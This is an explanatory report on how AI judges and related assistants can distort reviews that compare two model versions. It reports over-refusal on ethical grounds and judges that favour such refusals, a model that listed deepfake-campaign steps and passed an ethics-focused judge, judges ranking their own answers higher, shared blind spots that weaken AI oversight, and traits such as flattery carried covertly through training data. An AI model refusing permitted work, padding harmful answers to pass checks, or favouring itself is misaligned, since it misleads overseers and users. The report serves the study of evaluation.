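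Suppose the old version deserves an average of 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the new version deserves 3.8. A harsh judge that takes a point off every answer gives them 3.0 and 2.8, which preserves the difference of 0.2. Another judge adds half a point to any answer that contains a moral remark. If 20% of the old version's answers and 60% of the new version's contain one, this judge adds 0.1 to the old average and 0.3 to the new one. Both versions then score 4.1, which hides the drop in helpfulness.

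A judge can therefore be harmless for one pair of versions and misleading for the next. This also applies to judges that prefer long answers or answers from models in their own family.

Some evidence suggests that a judge's harshness cancels out in comparisons. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI judges that mark student essays, corrected for each judge's severity and found no reversals in leaderboard order that chance could not explain. But severity is the simplest kind of bias, and a judge's preference for certain values may depend much more on what the answers contain.

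### Refusals on ethical grounds

Updates often change how readily a model refuses, and AI judges seem to rate some refusals higher than users do. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, analysed 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where users had voted for one answer or declared a tie. A classifier separated ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or morality, from technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as lacking current data. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B then judged the same pairs.

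Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons when users judged them, 31% when GPT-4o did and 27% when Llama did. Technical refusals also won more often with GPT-4o as the judge (27%) than with users (16%), but they lost more often too, because GPT-4o declared far fewer ties. The table counts a tie as half a win, which removes this effect.

| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
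| Ordinary answer | 51.5% | 51% | 51.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Technical refusal | 35% | 34% | 29% |

GPT-4o rated refusals that gave an ethical reason higher than users did, but it rated technical refusals about the same, so it does not favor refusals in general. Llama also rated ethical refusals higher than users did, but it rated technical ones lower.

Suppose a new version refuses on ethical grounds in an extra 10% of prompts and ties with the old version on the rest. Based on the scores in the table, its overall score would be 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 28.5%, or 47.9%, with users as judges, and 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 40.5%, or 49.1%, with GPT-4o as the judge. These scores are about 2.2 points and 1 point below an even split, so a reviewer who relied on GPT-4o's score would miss more than half of the drop in user preference.

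The true figure may be higher, because the table includes pairs where both answers were refusals. Pasch also ran a regression that adjusts for the other answer's type and the length of both answers. With those estimates, the new version would get 47.0% from users and 49.1% from GPT-4o, so the judge would miss about 70% of the loss.

People may submit different kinds of prompts when they get refusals, so votes alone cannot show how much of users' dislike is caused by the refusal itself. This matters less for the gap between users and judges, since both assessed the same pairs. The age of the judges is a bigger limitation, because newer ones may be less lenient. Ethical refusals are still common. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) analysed 3,200 responses to see how models justify refusals and found that most of the models gave ethical reasons.

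Pasch suspects that the judges favour ethical refusals because their own training rewarded safe behaviour, but could not access that training to confirm this. If so, a judge might also reward an answer that does not refuse but appears concerned about ethics. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes one such case. When asked in Telugu how to run a deepfake advertising campaign without the spokesperson's permission, a model listed the steps and added a short section on ethics. The AI judge accepted the answer because it discussed ethics. If a new version added such sections to harmful answers, such a judge might score it as safer.

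Users' votes are not the right standard for refusals either, because a refusal can protect someone other than the user, or protect a user who would have preferred an answer. Pasch makes a similar point about children and other vulnerable users, and does not claim that either users or judges are right.

Other studies show that users' reactions reveal little about whether a refusal was justified. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants rated how ethically appropriate a chatbot's responses were. The way the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in their ratings, while the intent behind the request explained 0.04%. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals.

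In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) measured what users do after a refusal. The method works because a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. In seven of the 13 cases with enough data, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. A developer would want to know about this effect, but a user leaving after the model refuses to help with a crime is not evidence that the model should have helped.

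A developer can avoid much of the problem by having the judge identify ethical refusals instead of picking the better answer. The extra 10% should then be easy to see, and reviewers can read a sample of the newly refused prompts and decide whether the model should have answered them.

### Political leanings

A judge's political leanings may partly cancel out as well. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) had AI models role-play decisions on subjects such as unions and free healthcare. Three AI judges, versions of Grok, GPT and Claude, scored the responses from −100 (right-leaning) to +100 (left-leaning). They were chosen because their own political scores had differed in early tests.

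To check the judges, Khetan and Khetan gave them three control texts. On average, the judges scored a clearly left-leaning text at +50.1, a clearly right-leaning one at −62.3 and a balanced one at +15.5. If the third text really was balanced, the judges' neutral point is about 15 points toward the left-leaning (positive) end of the scale.

A neutral point of +15.5 would matter for any claim about where a single model stands. Seven of the eight models in the study averaged between +25 and +39, so they would lean left by only 9 to 23 points. It would matter much less when comparing two versions. If the old version scored +30 and the new one +20, the new version would have moved 10 points to the right wherever the neutral point is.

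However, the bias may not be the same across the scale. The right-leaning text scored 78 points away from the balanced one, and the left-leaning text only 35 points away. If the two texts were equally partisan, a version that moved to the right would appear to change more than twice as much as one that moved equally far to the left. One text of each kind is not enough to show whether the difference came from the texts or the judges. The judges gave the balanced text very similar scores, but judges that shared a bias would do the same.

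Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) used two checks in *Poli-Bias* that a developer could copy. To test whether models treat countries even-handedly, they gave seven models pairs of prompts that described the same violation of international law with the aggressor and target swapped. Claude Opus 4.5 scored from 0 to 15 how unequally each model treated the two countries.

For the first check, a second judge, GLM-4.7, rescored the same responses. Its average scores for the models were 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude's, but it ranked the models in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.93). Most of the disagreement was therefore a constant difference in strictness, which cancels out when comparing two models. The rest could still shift the gap between them by up to 0.7 points. Claude's scores for the three least even-handed models were less than half a point apart, and two versions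 of one product might easily be as close.

For the second check, Abboud and colleagues hid the names of the countries from the judges. Claude's new scores agreed with its original ones almost as well as when it repeated the task with the names visible (0.97 compared with 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that Claude's opinions about particular countries had little effect on its scores. Hiding information can reveal a bias that a name or label might trigger, but not a bias about refusals, because a judge has to see a refusal to score it.

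### Problems that no judge notices

A bias that is the same for both versions may still hide a difference if the judge does not respond to the quality in question. The first formula assumes that the score rises by one point whenever the true value does. A more realistic version includes the judge's sensitivity:

score = sensitivity × true value + bias

If the bias is constant, the difference in scores equals the sensitivity times the true difference. A sensitivity of 0.5 halves every difference, and a sensitivity of zero removes it.

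In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), AI judges appeared to have close to zero sensitivity to bias. The study used about 3,000 answers to 524 questions asked by community health workers in Rwanda. Five AI models wrote most of the answers, and local clinicians wrote the rest. Six other Rwandan clinicians and five AI judges rated the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including whether the answers avoided bias based on characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity or wealth. The AI judges gave almost every answer full marks on this criterion, while the clinicians saw problems in some of them.

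With any of these judges, a developer would probably find no change even if the new version's advice had become worse for poor patients. Both versions would score close to perfect, which would look like good news. A developer should therefore be suspicious when every answer gets the same mark on a trait, and could add a few clearly biased answers to see whether the judge marks them down.

The AI judges did not fail in the same way when rating how well the answers accounted for local conditions, so unfamiliarity with Rwanda probably does not fully explain the failure. Their prompt was fairly simple, with four examples of human scores, and more detailed guidance might have helped.

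The judges' other biases were more varied. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight of the eleven criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on eight. Williams and colleagues tried combining the judges so that opposite biases would offset each other. The best combination matched the clinicians on five criteria, while the best single judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched them on four. No combination matched them on demographic bias, because all the judges shared that fault and averaging could not remove it.

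The comparison assumes that the clinicians were right. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that medicine often has no agreed definition of a correct answer, and that an AI judge may disagree with people because it is closer to the truth. That explanation is less plausible when several AI judges find no bias in any of thousands of answers, and when the clinicians who disagree with them treat patients in the country concerned.

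### Words with more than one meaning

For some traits, it is unclear what the true value in the formula would be. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses what happens when a language model has to apply a word with several legitimate meanings. One of its examples is OpenAI's instructions for an AI judge of political bias in ChatGPT. The instructions rely on terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints", which different political traditions understand differently.

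To give a score, the judge has to settle on one meaning. The score does not show which meaning the judge used, or that there was a choice. The developer may then treat the score as a measurement, although it depends on a value judgment that nobody at the company made. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this "normative smuggling".

How an AI judge defines a value can change the direction of a result as well as its size, so two judges could report opposite changes without either making a mistake. Suppose a user asks whether rent control works. The old version gives equal space to both sides. The new version spends most of its answer on the view that it attributes to most economists and mentions the other side briefly. The new version is less objective if "objectivity" means giving each side equal treatment, but it may be more objective if the word means following the weight of expert opinion.

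The Poli-Bias study involved a similar choice. Its judge treated a refusal as unequal only if the model refused for one country and not for the other. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, often refused both versions of a prompt, which helped it get the best score for even-handedness. The judge's definition is reasonable, but a developer who thinks even-handedness requires engaging with both sides would want a different one. In this case the researchers stated the rule, so readers can disagree with it.

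AI judges interpret the same rule differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five judges decide whether responses complied with 56 general rules of the kind developers use to guide a model's behaviour. The judges disagreed about many of the rules. Whether they leaned towards a rule's literal wording or its purpose varied by judge and by rule. Instructions on how to interpret the rules reduced the disagreement.

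Gur-Arieh and colleagues doubt that more agreement among AI judges solves the problem. They cite a rule about what benefits humanity. AI judges disagreed on it in 85% of the scenarios, and the researchers argue that reasonable people would disagree too. If all the judges had agreed, they would still have been choosing one of several defensible meanings, and the choice would have been harder to notice.

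A more precise definition helps when a word has several distinct meanings, but it leaves borderline cases. A developer who defines objectivity as equal treatment must still decide whether two sentences for one side and three for the other count as equal.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that tests each case against several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the case to people if the verdicts differ. A developer could similarly write out two or three meanings of "objectivity" and have the judge compare the versions under each. If the new version scores lower under all of them, the result does not depend on the choice of meaning. If the results conflict, the reviewers should see all of them and decide which meaning the product should follow.

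### Human raters as the alternative

Human raters also have values, and they disagree with each other. In the Rwandan study, the odds that clinicians would give an answer a higher rating were 2.65 times as great if a person had written it. The study reports a comparable figure for four AI judges, and all four had a weaker preference for answers from their own model family than the clinicians had for human answers. The clinicians' preference may be partly justified, since local colleagues might give more suitable advice, but it could also be prejudice.

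Pairs of AI judges also agreed more than pairs of clinicians did, with an average kappa of 0.53 compared with 0.32. On a measure of agreement across the whole group, the clinicians scored slightly higher (0.55 compared with 0.50), mainly because some AI judges differed from the rest. When AI judges rated the answers again, their average kappa with their own earlier ratings was 0.90.

This consistency is an advantage when comparing versions. A developer can have the same judge score every release by the same standard, whereas a human panel's standard shifts as members leave or change their minds. But the developer has to make sure the provider does not update the judge between releases. AI judges are also cheaper than people. Even the most expensive one in the Rwandan study cost about 12 cents per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician.

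A judge can also be consistently wrong, as the tests of answer order showed. If GPT-4o is lenient towards ethical refusals, it will understate their downside for users in every release that adds them, and scoring more answers will not correct the error. Human raters can share a bias too, but when they disagree, the developer at least learns that the question is unsettled.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give further reasons for treating the two differently. One model may settle the meaning of a word for many users, and people often take its answer as final when they would argue with a colleague. Courts and medical bodies also interpret contested terms, but they usually explain their reasoning and let others challenge it. These concerns apply less to a developer that publishes its judge's instructions and lets reviewers overrule the scores.

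Checking an AI judge against people is harder when a question has several reasonable answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* shows that forcing raters to pick a single rating can seriously bias the check, because people and AI judges may choose differently among defensible ratings. A developer could instead let human raters mark every rating they consider reasonable, and count the judge as wrong only if its rating falls outside that set.

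If the judge and the human raters still differ, the developer may be able to correct the judge. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) models the systematic gaps between the two and uses a small number of human labels to bring a judge's verdicts closer to people's. For a version pair, the most useful labels would come from answers that show what changed, such as new refusals, because the judge's bias on those answers won't cancel out between the versions. But a judge corrected with Chatbot Arena votes would penalize ethical refusals as much as those users did. So before collecting any labels, the developer has to decide whose judgments the AI judge should match.

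## Assistants related to the model under review

The assistant that helps reviewers compare two model versions is often related to both. OpenAI's CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 family and criticised ChatGPT's code, and OpenAI used its own coding agent to trace the goblins. A developer can run its own models cheaply and without sending an unreleased version's answers to a competitor. The best assistant it has may also be the previous release of the model under review.

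An assistant related to the model under review may favour answers from its own family (same-family preference) or, if it is itself one of the two versions, its own answers (self-preference). It may also overlook a trait it shares with the new version. If the same reward for warmth shaped both models, for example, the assistant might treat the new version's flattery as ordinary politeness. Reviewers can at least question a biased verdict, but they may never learn of a difference the assistant didn't report.

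### Separating preference from quality

A judge may often pick its own family's answers because they are better, not because it is biased. To account for this, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had different judges compare the same answers. The answers and judges came from four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, but never judged its own answers. A family scored 100% for a pair if it won in both orders and 50% if the verdict changed with the order.

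The table compares the scores that different judges gave to the same family's answers, because the families' answers differed in quality. Qwen's were the strongest of the four and Yi's were the weakest. If each judge's scores for its own family were compared with its scores for the other families, the Qwen judge would look heavily biased (a gap of 16 percentage points) and the Yi judge would look neutral (−0.4 points).

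| Family that wrote the answers | Score from its own family's judge | Average score from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The differences were calculated from unrounded scores. All four judges favoured models related to them, the Qwen and Yi judges to the same degree. The effect remained when Awuni and colleagues accounted for human verdicts on some of the pairs, although the two human raters agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they labelled.

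Familiarity may partly explain this preference. On average, a judge assigned each token of a same-family answer about twice the probability it assigned a token of another family's answer. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove familiarity is the cause. If it is, an assistant may not favour two versions of the same product equally. An assistant built on the older version would probably assign higher probability to that version's phrasing, and might therefore favour it.

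### Judges that rank their own answers

The models in that study date from 2024, but Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found self-preference in much newer ones. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. The researchers calculated the bias for each answer as follows:

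rank bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If the outside judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the bias is two places. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the outside judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

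Counting how often each model preferred its own answers would have given a misleading measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked them highly, so its bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answers in just 18.8% of comparisons, yet still ranked them higher than the other judges did. Scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. Its low scores may only mean that it marked all answers harshly.

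Hiding who wrote each answer did not prevent the bias. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names for 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges may therefore be responding to something in the answers, such as their style or the view of good medical advice they reflect. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so a model's high ranking of its own answers may sometimes be justified.

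This is harder to resolve for values. A model trained to be cautious will probably write cautious answers and also rate caution highly. It would then rank its own answers higher than other judges would, even if it applied the same standard to every answer.

Ansari and colleagues also compared families. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This average mixes a model's preference for its own answer with its preference for its sibling's, but combining it with the 1.22 figure makes it possible to separate them. Let *o* be the average advantage a model gives its own answer, and *s* the advantage it gives its sibling's, both relative to judges from other families. Since one of the seven outside judges is the sibling, the two results are:

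*o* − *s*/7 = 1.22

(*o* + *s*)/2 = 1.27

The solution is a preference of about 1.4 places for a model's own answer and 1.2 places for its sibling's. If an older version compared its own answers with a newer version's, most of its preference might therefore cancel out. But these figures are averages over very different judges, and some of the siblings were larger or smaller models of the same generation rather than successive versions.

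### Weaker effects and the power of labels

Other studies have found a weaker preference or none. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Two of the models that wrote the answers, Sarvam-M and Qwen3, were from the same families as some of the judges. These judges' ratings of answers from their own family differed from the other judges' ratings by at most 0.035 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

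This null result covers only two families. The judges' scores on this benchmark also correlated weakly, averaging only about 0.09 with human scores and 0.18 with each other's, so the ratings may have been too noisy to reveal a subtle preference. Still, the result shows that a developer cannot assume a related judge is biased in every task.

The direction of the bias may also vary. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between their own answers and others of similar quality. They compared how often each model chose its own answer with how often it chose a given answer when neither answer was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had decided which answers were equally good, so a model that seemed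 to undervalue its own work may just have disagreed with their judgments.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison altogether. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, and rated their own and one another's sets from 1 to 7. Most models gave their own sets higher average ratings. But this preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and how harshly each judge rated, and excluded two judges that used two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings.

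Chae and colleagues then told the judges that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. Sets labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, whether or not the label was true. In a follow-up with written research proposals, the same label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score.

These results seem to conflict with the medical study, where showing names slightly reduced the bias. One possible reason is that a model may not recognise its own product name, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. In any case, a developer should avoid telling an assistant that one of the answers is its own or its predecessor's. To check whether the assistant still favours such answers when they are unlabelled, the developer can have an unrelated model judge the same answers, as Findeis and colleagues did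 when they replaced a Gemini judge with a Claude one.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

An assistant with no preference for its relatives can still share their blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' mistakes are. Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

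similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of the questions (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how confident it is.

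Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

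They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. The evidence is correlational and comes from questions with fixed answers, so it doesn't show that models increasingly share blind spots about values.

A model judging answers without an answer key tends to accept errors it would make itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, as a result, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models because they marked some correct answers as wrong. An older version used as an assistant could therefore report some of the newer version's improvements as faults.

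### What a second judge adds

A developer might add a second judge to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on whether the two judges miss the same things. If each judge misses a share *p* of the real differences, and their misses have a correlation of *r*, then:

share missed by both = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose each judge misses 30% of the differences. If their misses are independent, both judges miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the differences. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21, or 21.6%. Out of 200 real differences, the two judges together would overlook about 43 instead of 18.

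These numbers are realistic for current judges, at least in a related task. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 300 pairs from a safety dataset. The judges were wrong 29% of the time on average, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.60. A majority vote of the three was right in 68% of pairs, slightly less often than the average judge. On a more general test, the judges were right 92% of the time, but their errors were almost as strongly correlated (0.56). Picking the wrong answer is a different error from missing a value difference, so a developer would need to measure the correlation for its own task.

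One way to test whether two judges miss the same differences is to plant 60 of them and record which ones each judge misses. If each misses 18 and their errors are independent, they should have about five misses in common. If they have 13 in common, the correlation between their errors is about 0.6.

Choosing judges from different companies may not make their errors much less correlated. On the general test, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Very closely related judges can still have more correlated errors than other pairs. In one experiment, two small Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24.

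The leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models (a correlation of 0.07), but the small models were also much less accurate. A weaker judge might still be useful for suggesting possible differences, if someone checks them. Using a different type of judge may not be enough to avoid shared errors, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and typed decision models.

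### Agreement as weak evidence

Adding many judges does little to solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) uses a standard formula to estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

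Shared errors can also make a difference between two models look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 answer pairs, each judged by the same ten models. When they counted all 1,000 votes as separate observations, 79% of the samples showed a significant difference, compared with 52% when they counted each pair once. A developer who uses several judges should therefore calculate the margin of error from the number of prompts, not the number of votes.

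Agreement is even harder to interpret when there is no answer key. Mukherjee and colleagues also examined answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges rated each answer. The table shows the average correlation between raters on two of the criteria.

| Criterion | Between AI judges | Between people | Between AI judges and people |
|---|---|---|---|
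| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer does what the task requires | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the more subjective criterion, the AI judges agreed with each other as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. They seem to have shared a standard that differed from the human one. Averaging more judges brought the scores closer to people's, but the researchers estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would not match a human rater on this criterion. Questions about values are probably closer to the criterion in the first row than to the one in the second. If five AI judges all report that the new version is more respectful, their agreement may only reflect a shared idea of respect that many users would reject.

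### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A new version and its assistant can also share a trait that nobody would find by reading the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass a trait to another model with the same base through data that appears unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it with several open models:

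1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. The researchers train a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

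Anyone inspecting the filtered data would find no words, and so no mention of cats, but the data could still contain a trace of the preference. Earlier work that Nief and colleagues cite linked the effect to the places where the teacher and the student would predict different numbers. When researchers excluded those places from training, the effect disappeared.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In one Qwen model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%, but only to about 13% without the system prompt used in training. When they trained all of the model's weights instead, the effect vanished. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI models trained through the company's public service, but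 OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them. It is therefore uncertain how often ordinary product training passes on traits this way.

The experiments matter because developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, as OpenAI did when mentions of goblins entered its training data. If the assistant wrote some of the new version's training data, it could pass on a tendency to flatter even if a search of that data found no flattery. Testing the new version's behaviour is more likely to reveal the tendency, since direct questions revealed the trait in the experiments. The experiments concern training, so they do not suggest that an assistant picks up a trait by reading another model's answers.

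### Choosing between a related and an unrelated assistant

A related assistant may be better at recognising the model family's habits. An older version might identify a stock refusal that its successor has dropped, while an unrelated assistant would classify it only as an ordinary refusal. This is plausible given the finding that judges can predict text from related models more easily, but Awuni and colleagues did not test whether that helps a judge notice changes.

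An unrelated assistant should have less reason to favour either version, but its judgements will reflect another developer's values. Suppose that developer trained it to refuse briefly, and the new version explains its refusals at greater length than the old one. The assistant might describe the longer explanations as moralising. This bias would not cancel out in the comparison, because it would count against the new version more than the old one.

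A developer could use a related assistant to propose differences between the versions and an unrelated one to check, from unlabeled answers, which version shows each difference more. Neither assistant should decide whether a change is an improvement. People should read the answers wherever the two assistants disagree, along with a random sample of pairs in which neither reported a difference, since both may have missed the same one.

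## How reviewers' judgments change when they see AI help

An assistant can change a reviewer's judgment by pointing out something the reviewer missed. It can also anchor the reviewer's judgment by answering first, especially if its answer is plausible. According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI help with fact-checking, over-reliance usually means accepting incorrect output from an AI system or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate.

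A developer can measure anchoring by comparing reviewers' judgments with and without the assistant's help, but measuring over-reliance also requires knowing when the assistant was wrong. Developers usually can't establish this for judgments about values, so they can measure how much the assistant changed reviewers' judgments but not whether those changes were justified.

### Labels that follow the suggestions

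The experiment closest to a reviewer's task is in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), where 410 crowdworkers produced more than 7,000 annotations. They mainly labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in which New Yorkers discussed vaccines and community support during the pandemic. For each excerpt, they chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Basing decisions on data". People often disagreed about which labels applied, much as reviewers might disagree about whether an answer is moralising.

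Five annotators labelled each excerpt in each of four conditions. One group had no help. Another saw GPT-4's labels as a list of "suggested tags", and a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. The fourth group saw a form with GPT-4's labels already highlighted. The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose.

| Condition | Chosen by at least 3 of 5 people | Chosen by at least 4 | Chosen by all 5 |
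|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| GPT-4's suggestions, in any of the three forms | 81–87% | 56–65% | 28–38% |

Unanimous agreement was highest, at 38%, when labels were pre-highlighted. People adopted most of the suggestions even when told that they came from AI. When people worked without help, 60% of GPT-4's labels did not get a majority. Once people saw these labels as suggestions, between 68% and 78% of them gained a majority, assuming that the other 40% of GPT-4's labels all kept theirs.

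Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. They took longer, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without suggestions, although part of the extra time may have been spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They did about as well on simple comprehension checks as annotators without suggestions, so they were still reading.

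Some of the change may have been an improvement, because a suggestion can remind people of a label they overlooked in a long list. But such changes could also alter a study's conclusions. Unaided annotators applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, which made it the rarest of the personal motives for getting vaccinated. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19, which tied it for second most common.

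### Why aided judgments cannot check the assistant

Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the annotators' majority labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that the model found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against the labels of annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B's score similarly rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators had seen its suggestions, though neither model had become any better at the task.

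A simple model shows what happens. Let *a* be the share of suggestions that reviewers would have chosen anyway, and *d* the share of the rest that they accept because the assistant suggested them. Then:

measured agreement = *a* + *d* × (1 − *a*)

When *a* is 40% and *d* is 70%, measured agreement is 82%. With a much worse assistant, where *a* is 10%, it would still be 73%. Reviewers would probably reject more suggestions from an assistant that bad, but measured agreement would still depend heavily on how deferential they were.

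Agreement among reviewers, which researchers often treat as a sign that the reviewers' labels are reliable, may also come from their having seen the same AI suggestion. If an AI judge labels the new version as more flattering in 300 pairs of answers, and reviewers who saw the judge's labels confirm 270 of them, the developer has not shown that the judge is 90% accurate.

*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a tool that shows reviewers an AI judge's proposed labels and highlights, then uses the reviewed labels to decide which AI judges are good enough to use. As a safeguard, reviewers must choose a label themselves instead of clicking to approve the judge's. This may help a little, but the annotators who saw GPT-4's labels as a list also had to make each selection themselves, and they still adopted most of GPT-4's labels. The labels used to check a judge should come from people who have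 not seen output from that judge or a closely related model. CriticGPT's reviewers could not have provided such a check because they started from a form already filled with its critique.

### Evidence without a verdict

According to *Show me the evidence*, most remedies for over-reliance on AI either encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves or help them understand how reliable the AI is, for example through explanations and statements of confidence. Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* tested both approaches with crowdworkers who judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. For each sentence, an AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict and a confidence score.

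The researchers divided the crowdworkers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and one saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant had little confidence, because a system that combines human and AI ratings would leave such sentences to people. The assistant's verdict was right for only 60.5% of the 280.

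| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| All of these and a confidence score | 84% | Significantly lower than with no help |

People who saw the assistant's whole output did best when the assistant was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than people with no help, even though the display repeatedly warned that the information could be misleading. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also led to over-reliance. A wrong verdict shown alone lowered accuracy too, but the drop could be due to chance. Only search results with quotations improved accuracy when the assistant was right without lowering it when the assistant was wrong.

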